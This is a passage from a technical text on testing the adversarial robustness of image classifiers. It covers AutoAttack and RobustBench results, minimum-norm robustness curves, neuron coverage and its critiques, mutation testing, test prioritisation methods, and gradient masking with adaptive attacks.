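The third part is the *fast adaptive boundary* attack (FAB). It treats the border between the correct class and one other class as locally flat and tries to move the input to that border with the smallest possible change. FAB uses the gradients of the scores, not of a loss computed from probabilities, so it can still work on some models with masked gradients.

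*Square Attack* uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. This is slower than following a gradient but can still make progress when the gradient is zero or misleading.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models with no random element, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original team's, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps that required far more computation.

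Five CIFAR-10 defences show why the tool needs different kinds of attack. Each figure is the percentage of test images the model still classified correctly at an epsilon of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
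| Control of the decision boundary | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Penalty on the input gradients | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Activation that keeps only the largest values | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the plain adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agreed to within half a point. On another network, using only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD would have given a robust accuracy of 89% when the true figure was zero. FAB found no adversarial examples against the last defence, where Square Attack did better than all the gradient methods. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable single attack, staying within 12 points of the best of the four on every model.

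Small differences between the old and new figures can also arise without a stronger attack, because some papers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models from released code, but neither reason explains drops of 30 points or more.

Croce and Hein ran nine further tests on defences with a random element, which can give different answers for the same picture on different runs. They averaged the gradient over 20 runs before each step. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

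Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. A longer attack, which included 30 restarts of Square Attack, has since reduced the robust accuracy of the last defence in the table further. It is now listed at 7.40% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others maintain. A defence with an unusual design may also need testing with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence.

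### Following an attack step by step

AutoAttack returns one number for one epsilon. Some researchers have hoped to learn more from an attack's path, such as how quickly the loss climbs or how steady the gradient is. Durgule tested this idea by comparing three versions of a small network that classifies grey images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The study used PGD with 20 steps and three restarts.

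| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded every step of a single PGD run for 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 are almost 60 points apart. The gradient's direction was less steady in the more robust of the two. At the first step, the agreement between successive gradients averaged 0.198 in that network and 0.758 in the other, where 1 means the same direction. According to Durgule, the number of steps before the first wrong label separated the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, the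 one trained at ε = 0.1 failed at scattered times, and the third still classified many pictures correctly through all 20 steps.

The gradient result is a useful warning, since a smooth path could easily be mistaken for a sign of a strong model. The loss result is much weaker than it looks. Durgule recorded the reported paths at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so a tester should expect similar losses. The experiment covers one small network and one dataset, but its accuracy figures show that a tester who stopped at ε = 0.1 would have judged the two networks almost equal, even though doubling the limit to 0.2 nearly destroys the robust accuracy of one of them.

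### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

Instead of relying on one limit, a tester can use a *minimum-norm attack*, which searches for the smallest change to each picture that makes the model wrong. One such attack, a modification of Auto-PGD, adjusts the limit as it runs. When it finds a failure, it shrinks the limit towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise, it widens the limit. On the two-input classifier, this search would approach the smallest such change, 0.05.

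With one distance d for each picture, the tester can draw the *robustness curve*:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test pictures with d > ε

An invented test with five pictures shows how the curve works. The distances are in grey levels, and a distance of 0 means the model already gets the picture wrong.

| Model | Distances to the nearest failure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
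|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 5, 9, 12 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Model B is better at 4/255 but useless at 8/255, and testing at only one of these limits would not show both results. Like a single robust accuracy, a measured curve is an upper estimate, because the smallest perturbation an attack finds may be larger than the smallest one that fools the model, but never smaller.

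In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. As the limit varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L-infinity. These shifts are a smaller problem for the standard tests than they seem, because under L-infinity the team found only one pair of models that changed places above the usual limit. Most of the movement there must therefore happen at smaller limits, where the order depends increasingly on clean accuracy.

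The choice of norm made a larger difference. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity fell into the bottom half under the other three norms, which were L2, L1 (the sum of all the changes) and L0 (the number of changed pixels). At the usual L1 limit of 12, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 9.1%. Another model, trained against L1 changes, had 52.0% robust accuracy at that limit but 35.5% under L-infinity, compared with 66.5% for the first model. A robustness figure is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles kinds of changes that the tester did not try.

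Scionis and colleagues also built sets of minimum-norm attacks with a fixed budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 *queries* (forward or backward passes) per picture. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. At 12,000 queries and the usual limits, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under L2 and on 10 under L1. Under L-infinity they did so on only 5, and AutoAttack's scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Over the whole L-infinity curve, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

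For the most common test, an L-infinity limit fixed in advance, AutoAttack therefore remains the better choice, and it usually needs fewer than 12,000 queries. The new attacks are more useful when the limit is uncertain or the norm is L2. But they all follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they do not give faithful results for models that hide their gradients or contain steps that have no gradient. For those models, AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

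### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for them, with AutoAttack or another attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in the paper *RobustBench* that they accept only models that give the same answer every time, generally have non-zero gradients, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

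The leading entries in spring 2026 were as follows. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Test | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 22 May 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 22 May 2026 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 3 April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first row is the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, and part of its remaining error comes from the invalid pictures they identified. Scores rose quickly for several years, from 44.04% for PGD adversarial training in a 2018 paper to 59.53% for the best entry from 2019 and 66.56% for the best from 2021. In early April 2026 the CIFAR-10 list contained no paper from 2025 or 2026, so it may lag behind current research.

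The ranking of CIFAR-10 models depends on which attack results are used. The second-placed model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the leader's, but only 73.10% under another attack adapted to an unusual operation inside the network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack results and therefore names this model as the most robust.

Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy defended models lose. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity average 87.49%, which is 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gap is 8.52 points. Compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design, the gaps are larger, at 12.01 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.88 on ImageNet, but these figures include the advantage of bigger networks and extra training data. The leading defended models lose less. One CIFAR-10 entry that mixes a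 robust network with an ordinary one keeps 95.23% clean accuracy, though it ranks eighth, with 68.06% robust accuracy.

Some models on this leaderboard do much worse in fog than an undefended one. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in heavy artificial fog, while three models with good L-infinity scores correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that benchmark.

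*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than RobustBench's figures, for a network trained without adversarial examples. The network's internal units start from random states, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They say the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, which excludes random models. They also tried transferred attacks and attacks without gradients, which is reassuring, but the nine random defences that Croce and Hein re-tested are a reason to wait for outside attacks before treating this as a record.

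### What an evaluation costs

AutoAttack needs more computation on robust models than on fragile ones, because it runs four attacks in turn and stops testing a picture as soon as one succeeds. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back, the L-infinity test used an average of 192 queries per picture on the weakest model and 6,691 on one of the strongest. At 6,691 queries per picture, testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures takes about 67 million passes through the network. Ordinary training uses two passes per picture, so the same number of passes would cover about 670 rounds of training on the 50,000 training pictures.

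The worked example in the RobustBench library shows roughly how long attacks take. Its model classifies 46 of 50 pictures correctly before any attack, 29 after a simple PGD attack, and 26 after a reduced form of the two versions of Auto-PGD, which takes 17 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would take almost an hour, even without FAB or Square Attack, though faster hardware and larger batches would shorten this. Fifty pictures are enough to show that one attack is stronger than another, but far too few to score the model, because the margin of error on 26 of 50 (52%) is 14 points either way. The model scores 59.53% on the full test.

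A tester can save much of this computation by running a faster attack first. If 20 steps of PGD push the model below the required robust accuracy, the model has failed the requirement, and a stronger attack cannot change that result. The full AutoAttack is worth running only on models that pass.

Scionis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to comparisons between two models. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries per picture is already below the current model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model and skip the remaining 8,000 queries, because further attacks can only lower its curve. If the curves are close, the tester resumes the run where it stopped. This shortcut assumes that 12,000 queries were enough for the current model, since a better attack might lower that curve too.

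## Judging whether a set of tests is thorough

An attack searches only near the pictures it starts from, so even a strong attack can miss failures elsewhere. A tester with 10,000 pictures therefore also has to judge whether they test the network thoroughly. Programmers have two established ways to judge a set of tests. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests run, and mutation testing plants small faults in the program and counts how many the tests detect. Researchers have adapted both to neural networks, but the evidence for coverage is weaker.

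### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Line coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a network has been tested, so Pei and colleagues measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold. In their illustration, a photograph of a red car pushes five of a network's eight neurons above zero, for a coverage of 62.5%. Their printed formula requires a neuron to pass the threshold for *every* input, which contradicts their description and would mean that adding tests could never raise coverage. With the threshold at 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test digits together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three digit classifiers.

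The argument for neuron coverage assumes that each neuron responds to some feature of the input. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. It might mistake a clown for a car because of the red nose, and a test set without clowns would never reveal this. But neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would activate the two neurons separately, so the measure would count both as covered although no test had activated them at once.

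DeepXplore is a program that generates tests with this measure as one of its goals. It needs several networks trained for the same task, because it uses their disagreement as the test oracle, much as differential testing does for libraries. It starts from an unlabelled picture x that every network puts in the same class c, chooses one network j at random, and changes the picture to increase

objective = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

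F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum runs over all the networks except j. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the three parts. The procedure is:

```
repeat, taking the starting pictures in turn:
    c = the class that all the networks give to x
    j = one network, chosen at random
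    repeat:
        n = a neuron that no test has activated yet
        g = gradient of the objective with respect to x
        g = g, limited to the kinds of change the tester allows
        x = x + step size × g
        if network j and the others now disagree:
            save x, update the coverage record and stop
until coverage reaches the target
```

Suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.90. With λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term left out, the objective is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.90. If the program darkens the picture until the probabilities are 0.88, 0.85 and 0.30, the objective rises to 1.43, and the third network probably no longer classifies the picture as a car.

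DeepXplore's search resembles PGD, but it has no epsilon to limit the size of a change. Pei and colleagues instead limited the kind of change. The program could lighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with one rectangle, or add small black specks like dirt on a lens. These changes can be large and still leave the object recognisable, but someone has to check that it is.

Given 2,000 starting inputs per network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. For the three ImageNet classifiers, it found 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996. Finding one took about a second on average on a laptop. A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong but doesn't show which, and like any differential test, the method misses mistakes that all the networks share. The networks must also differ enough. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by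 one image, the program found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When the classifiers differed by one filter per layer, it found one in about 70 steps.

These counts show that the search works, but not that the coverage term helps it. Pei and colleagues tested that term in three runs on MNIST. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found, for example from 871 to 776. They reported that it also made the generated pictures 7% to 30% more diverse, but they measured diversity as the total pixel change between a generated picture and its starting picture. A higher value means that the program changed the pictures more, and the failures could still all have the same cause.

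### Activation ranges and surprise

Later measures record more than whether a neuron passed one threshold. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections. *K-multisection coverage* is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of its five sections. An output of 12 would count towards *boundary coverage*, which measures how far the tests cover values outside the training range. Another DeepGauge measure counts how many neurons have been among the n most active in their layer on at least one test.

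*Surprise adequacy* measures how unusual a test picture is compared with the training pictures. It collects the outputs of a layer's neurons into a list called an activation trace, then scores the test picture's trace by its distance from the training traces or by how likely it would be among them. To measure coverage, the tester sets an upper limit on the score, divides the range below it into buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test picture.

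All these measures depend on settings the tester chooses, such as the threshold, the number of sections or the layer, so a coverage of 80% means little to a reader who doesn't know those settings.

### Evidence that coverage tracks robustness or finds faults

High coverage might indicate that a network is more robust or that a test set finds more errors.

The main evidence on robustness comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. They then compared several coverage measures with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that could fool a network, so a higher score means a more robust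 network.

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, it was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage is less robust by the CLEVER score in about 65% of pairs. The only measure that correlated positively with the score counts unusually high outputs, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

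Dong and colleagues ran the same test pictures through every network, so this result compares networks rather than test sets. A network that activates many of its neurons on ordinary pictures is not thereby better tested. The CLEVER score is also only an estimate, and GoogLeNet, one of the four network families, often showed the opposite correlations from the others. In a second comparison, which bears more directly on testing, Dong and colleagues measured how much coverage rose when they added adversarial pictures to the test set, and how much the CLEVER score changed after retraining on such pictures. Larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness, and for one measure on CIFAR-10 they went with smaller ones.

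For test sets, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers, including 19 that evaluated these methods empirically. The results are mostly discouraging for neuron coverage:

- Zenan Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between coverage measures based on neuron outputs and the error rate on natural pictures. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests largely to the adversarial way in which programs had generated them.
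- Yan and colleagues (2024) kept the size of the test sets fixed and varied the share of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with that share, but the neuron measures did not track it.
- Yang and colleagues (2020) compared generators guided by coverage with gradient attacks. The attacks found more errors, and higher coverage did not bring better models.
- Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted violations of metamorphic relations. Some coverage measures correlated with the count, but the correlation changed with the size of the test set, the relation and the dataset.

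Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) asked whether neuron coverage is a sensible target when a program generates new tests. They examined how many errors the tests found, how natural the pictures looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They measured this spread as *output impartiality*, which is 0 if the network gives every test the same label and 1 if it uses all labels equally often. According to Guo and colleagues, the results cast doubt on neuron coverage as a target because raising it can make these other properties worse. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that the pictures were less natural and that coverage was, in some cases, negatively correlated with fault detection. A tester who adds tests until coverage reaches some percentage may therefore get a worse set of tests.

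Neuron coverage rises with the number of classes in a test set, at least while there are few. In the experiment by Pei and colleagues, two digits of the same class shared 74.2 of about 84 activated neurons on average, while two digits of different classes shared 45.9. Low coverage can therefore be a sign that a test set lacks whole classes. When the pictures have labels, counting the labels shows this more easily.

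Surprise coverage has the better record, but it measures how far the tests depart from the training data. It is useful for spotting unfamiliar pictures but less informative about small adversarial changes to familiar ones, unless those changes also produce unusual activations.

### More tests, lower coverage

Yuan and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses in 2023. They listed eight requirements for a good coverage measure, including that it should use the exact outputs of neurons without thresholds, account for how neurons vary together, and need no settings from the tester. Their measure, *Neural Coverage* (NLC), was the only one to meet all eight.

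NLC is built on variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer with m neurons, the program computes the covariance of every pair of neurons, which measures how far their outputs rise and fall together. (The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.) Then

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σ |covariance of neurons i and j|

and the total is the sum over all layers. With a single neuron, NLC is simply the variance of its output.

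Kim and colleagues showed that this number can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests produce the outputs +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

(10² + 10²)/2 = 100

The tester then adds two tests that produce +5 and −5:

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²)/4 = 62.5

The four tests include the original two, so they check everything those two did, but their coverage is lower. Neuron coverage cannot fall when tests are added, because a neuron counts as covered once any test activates it.

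Yuan and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed updating NLC only when a new test raises it. In the example, the program would ignore +5 and −5 and keep the value at 100. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, NLC rises from 0 to 25, and the other two tests raise it to 62.5, so the same four tests can score either 100 or 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by shuffling the test pictures 20 times. The lowest NLC was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

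NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that coverage of networks is not directly comparable with coverage of ordinary software and that developers should simply make NLC as large as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that, apart from the problem of falling values, this could work for automatic test generation, but they see little use in it for a developer deciding whether testing is finished. NLC is also meant to reflect all layers, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network Kim and colleagues examined.

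Kim and colleagues also disputed how Yuan and colleagues had tested NLC. That evaluation assumed that an ordinary test set must score higher than a smaller set of pictures that an attack had altered without changing the network's answers. But when Kim and colleagues planted 101 faults in CIFAR-10 classifiers, the ordinary pictures detected 44 and the altered ones 46. The result casts doubt on the assumed order, though the difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better tests. Kim and colleagues also seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 pictures.

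Two members of the team, Kim and Yoo, had helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival of NLC, but readers can check the arithmetic of the +10 and −10 example by hand. Dividing outputs into sections guarantees that coverage never falls, but it brings back the arbitrary settings that NLC had removed. Kim and colleagues suggest that some measure of volume might avoid both problems, though no one has shown that it does.

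### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing judges tests by what they detect. In ordinary software, a tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests again. The changed program is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if at least one of them fails. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score. If the tests still pass after a plus sign becomes a minus sign, they would probably also miss a real mistake in that line.

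For neural networks, a tool can plant the fault before or after training. DeepMutation (2018) introduced both methods. Before training, it might duplicate some of the data, mislabel some pictures or remove a layer, and then train the network again. After training, it changes the model directly, for example by adding noise to weights or switching off neurons. DeepCrime (2021), from a team led by Humbatova, plants faults only before training. Its 24 implemented changes include a lower learning rate, a missing activation function and a different loss. They come from studies of real mistakes, including the interviews and bug reports that Humbatova and colleagues had collected.

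Killing a network mutant is harder to define than killing an ordinary one, because two training runs of the same correct code give networks that disagree on some pictures by chance. DeepCrime therefore trains each mutant several times and uses a statistical test to decide whether it differs from the original.

A mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also detect real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked this on 86 real bugs for which they had both the faulty and the corrected version. They planted faults in the corrected version, using DeepCrime before training and a successor of DeepMutation after it, and trained every kind of model five times. For each test picture, they recorded how often the corrected network was right and the mutant wrong. This share is the picture's *killing probability*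 for the mutant, and they computed the same share for the real bug. They compared the two with these formulas, in which each sum runs over all test pictures:

coupling = Σ min(mutant, bug) / Σ mutant

similarity = Σ min(mutant, bug) / Σ max(mutant, bug)

For example, three pictures might have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant and 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0 for the real bug. Adding the smaller value for each picture gives 1.0, adding the larger gives 2.2, and the mutant's values add up to 1.2. Coupling is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83, so pictures that expose the mutant mostly expose the bug as well. Similarity is only 1.0/2.2 = 0.45, because the third picture always exposes the bug and never the mutant.

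Mutants made before training were more realistic than those made after it. They had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs and the highest typical similarity for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of the mutants made before training, but their statistical tests on all 86 bugs also found clear differences. Even so, the best changes made before training reached a median coupling of only about 0.60 and a median similarity of about 0.25, while similarity for changes made after training stayed below 0.20. Mutants imitated faults in the training data less well than faults in the program. So even a realistic mutant differs a good deal from the bug it stands for, and a high mutation score is only moderate evidence that the tests would catch real bugs.

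Realistic mutants also take a lot of computing time. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per bug, which at five runs each means 765 training runs. Other researchers cited by Ahmed and colleagues found that planting faults after training was about 61 times faster in one comparison and about 150 times faster in another. For a large image classifier, planting faults after training may be the only practical method.

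Ahmed and colleagues used ordinary test data, but mutation testing also suits robustness tests. The pixel-range fault described earlier, which shrank epsilon during adversarial training, would make a good mutant. It would probably survive a set of unaltered pictures, while a PGD attack at 8/255 should kill it easily. A team would learn from this that unaltered pictures cannot detect the loss of robustness, which no coverage figure would show.

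### Which pictures to label first

Robustness tests can usually reuse existing labels, but new pictures from users arrive without any. A company may have 10,000 of them and enough money to label only 500. *Test prioritisation* ranks the pictures so that those the model gets wrong should come first.

The simplest methods use the network's own probabilities. One is the margin, the highest class probability minus the second highest. A picture with 51% for "cat" and 48% for "dog" has a margin of 0.03 and is ranked near the front, while one with 99% for "cat" is ranked at the back. DeepGini, a widely used score, ranks a picture higher the more evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. According to Guo and colleagues, two earlier comparisons, by Ma and colleagues in 2021 and Weiss and colleagues in 2022, found that such uncertainty scores generally did better than coverage at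 choosing pictures.

Networks can also be confidently wrong, and two methods from 2026 try to catch these cases. NCIP, introduced in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), selects up to 30 copies of the network saved during training and measures how far each copy's probabilities for a picture differ from the final network's. If the answer for a picture kept changing during training, the final answer is likely to be wrong, even if the network is sure of it. NCIP puts this instability on the same scale as a score that is higher for smaller margins, then adds the two.

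To compare orderings, Liu and colleagues count the mistakes found after each picture, add up these counts, and divide by the total for a perfect order. A perfect order therefore scores 1. Suppose two of five pictures are mistakes. A perfect order gives running counts of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, a total of 9. If the mistakes come second and fourth, the counts are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, a total of 6, and the score is 6/9 = 0.67. The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 network with 95.54% clean accuracy.

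| Method | Ordinary pictures, first 500 | Ordinary pictures, all | Adversarial pictures, first 500 | Adversarial pictures, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.063 | 0.528 | 0.686 | 0.748 |
| Surprise, by likelihood | 0.502 | 0.787 | 0.932 | 0.829 |
| Surprise, by distance | 0.540 | 0.943 | 0.926 | 0.843 |
| DeepGini | 0.541 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.836 |
| TDPR | 0.461 | 0.922 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
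| NCIP | 0.563 | 0.952 | 0.944 | 0.926 |

Any sensible order is far better than a random one on ordinary pictures, where mistakes are rare. The differences between the good methods are much smaller. Across 14 combinations of data and network, NCIP had the best score over the whole set in 13 and over the first 500 pictures in 9. On adversarial pictures, a random order does well because the network gets most of them wrong. TDPR, a method that learns from how each picture's predictions developed during training, had the best average there. On the first 500 adversarial pictures, NCIP averaged 0.962 and DeepGini 0.964. DeepGini needs only the final network, so a team that did not save copies during training loses little by using it.

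Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, look for two signs of a mistake. A picture may lie between two classes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data while the network still gives a confident answer. A margin catches pictures that lie between classes but can miss the unfamiliar ones. Their method, DuFP, uses the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to check how closely the training pictures of each class surround the new picture. It ranks a picture as risky if a rival class surrounds it almost as closely as the predicted one, or if few training pictures of the predicted class are near it. Against 23 other methods on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial data, DuFP came first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the other four. It needs access to the training data, which NCIP does not. Liu and colleagues did not include DuFP in their comparison,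 so we can't tell from their results whether it is better than NCIP.

Pictures chosen in this way give a misleading estimate of accuracy. If a network is wrong on 446 of 10,000 pictures and a good ordering puts 280 of those mistakes among the first 500, those 500 have an error rate of 56%, while the true rate is about 4.5%. An accuracy estimate needs a random sample, so a team that wants both an accuracy figure and a list of failures has to divide its labelling budget. Methods that shrink a test set while trying to preserve its accuracy estimate have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues found in 2022 that earlier methods of this kind left out some classes altogether, which made their estimates less accurate.

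## Checking that the robustness test itself works

When an attack fails to make a model misclassify an image, the model may be robust on that image, or the attack may have missed a change that would cause an error. Attacks can have bugs or poorly chosen settings, and most of these faults make the model look more robust than it is.

### How a model can mislead an attack

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons a robustness test gives misleading results. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, define it as the case where adversarial examples exist but the gradient at a picture does not usefully point towards the nearest ones.

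The two-input classifier from the section on attacks shows how easily this happens. It computes 3a − 2b − 0.25 and predicts "truck" at a = b = 0.5, where the score is 0.25. Suppose a developer adds code that first rounds a and b to the nearest 0.1. Tiny changes to either input then don't affect the rounded values, so the gradient is exactly zero. PGD started at that point never moves, and the test wrongly counts the model as robust at ε = 0.1. The input a = 0.4, b = 0.6 is within that limit and still scores −0.25.

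The standard remedy, *backward pass differentiable approximation*, keeps the rounding when computing the score but computes the gradient as if rounding left the inputs unchanged. The gradient is then 3 for a and −2 for b, as in the original model. Two steps of 0.04 bring the inputs to 0.42 and 0.58, which round to 0.4 and 0.6, and the attack succeeds.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients like these *shattered*. It also describes defences that make gradients random, for example by resizing or shifting each picture differently every time. Other defences it describes run a network many times in a row, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. An attacker counters the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step, a method called *expectation over transformation*.

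The names of both remedies come from research in 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the team built an attack to overcome each type of effect.

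Masking is still common and can be unintentional. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, summarises two findings from 2025. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification, which cleans a picture with an image generator before classifying it, loses its apparent robustness once attackers compute the gradients correctly and take enough samples to account for its randomness.

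### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking, all of them nearly impossible if an attack works properly: a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, an attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can, random guessing finds failures that a gradient search misses, success doesn't rise as epsilon grows, or an attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails.

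The rounded classifier shows the third sign. If a tester draws a and b at random between 0.4 and 0.6, about one draw in five gives a wrong answer, while PGD started from the original point finds none. The second sign appeared in Croce and Hein's results. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat all the gradient attacks on the activation that keeps only the largest values. RobustBench now flags a model when this happens.

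These signs are useful warnings, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They point out that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case of masking.

### Attacks designed for one defence

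To build an *adaptive attack*, the attacker reads the defence's code, finds the component that stops ordinary attacks, and replaces it with something that has a useful gradient. The loss also has to cover the whole defence. For example, if a second program rejects suspicious pictures, the altered picture must fool both the classifier and that program.

A weak attack can make a defence look far more robust than it is. One defence compresses each picture as a JPEG file before classifying it. Its designers could not compute gradients through the compression, so they attacked the network without it and then tested the resulting pictures on the defended network. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated this attack on a version of the defence and measured 74% robust accuracy. When they approximated the compression in the backward pass and used a stronger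 loss, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published detailed guidelines for evaluating defences, but these had less effect than one might hope. A year later, a group led by Florian Tramèr examined 13 defences published after the guidelines and, according to Pintor and colleagues, found that all 13 evaluations had overestimated robustness. Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence no longer takes new ideas, only patiently applying known techniques until one works or all have failed. That describes past breaks well, but when every technique has failed, the tester still has to work out whether the model is robust or one of the techniques was applied badly. A few checks can help to tell these apart, and those that take the least work should come first.

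### Raising epsilon until the attack must succeed

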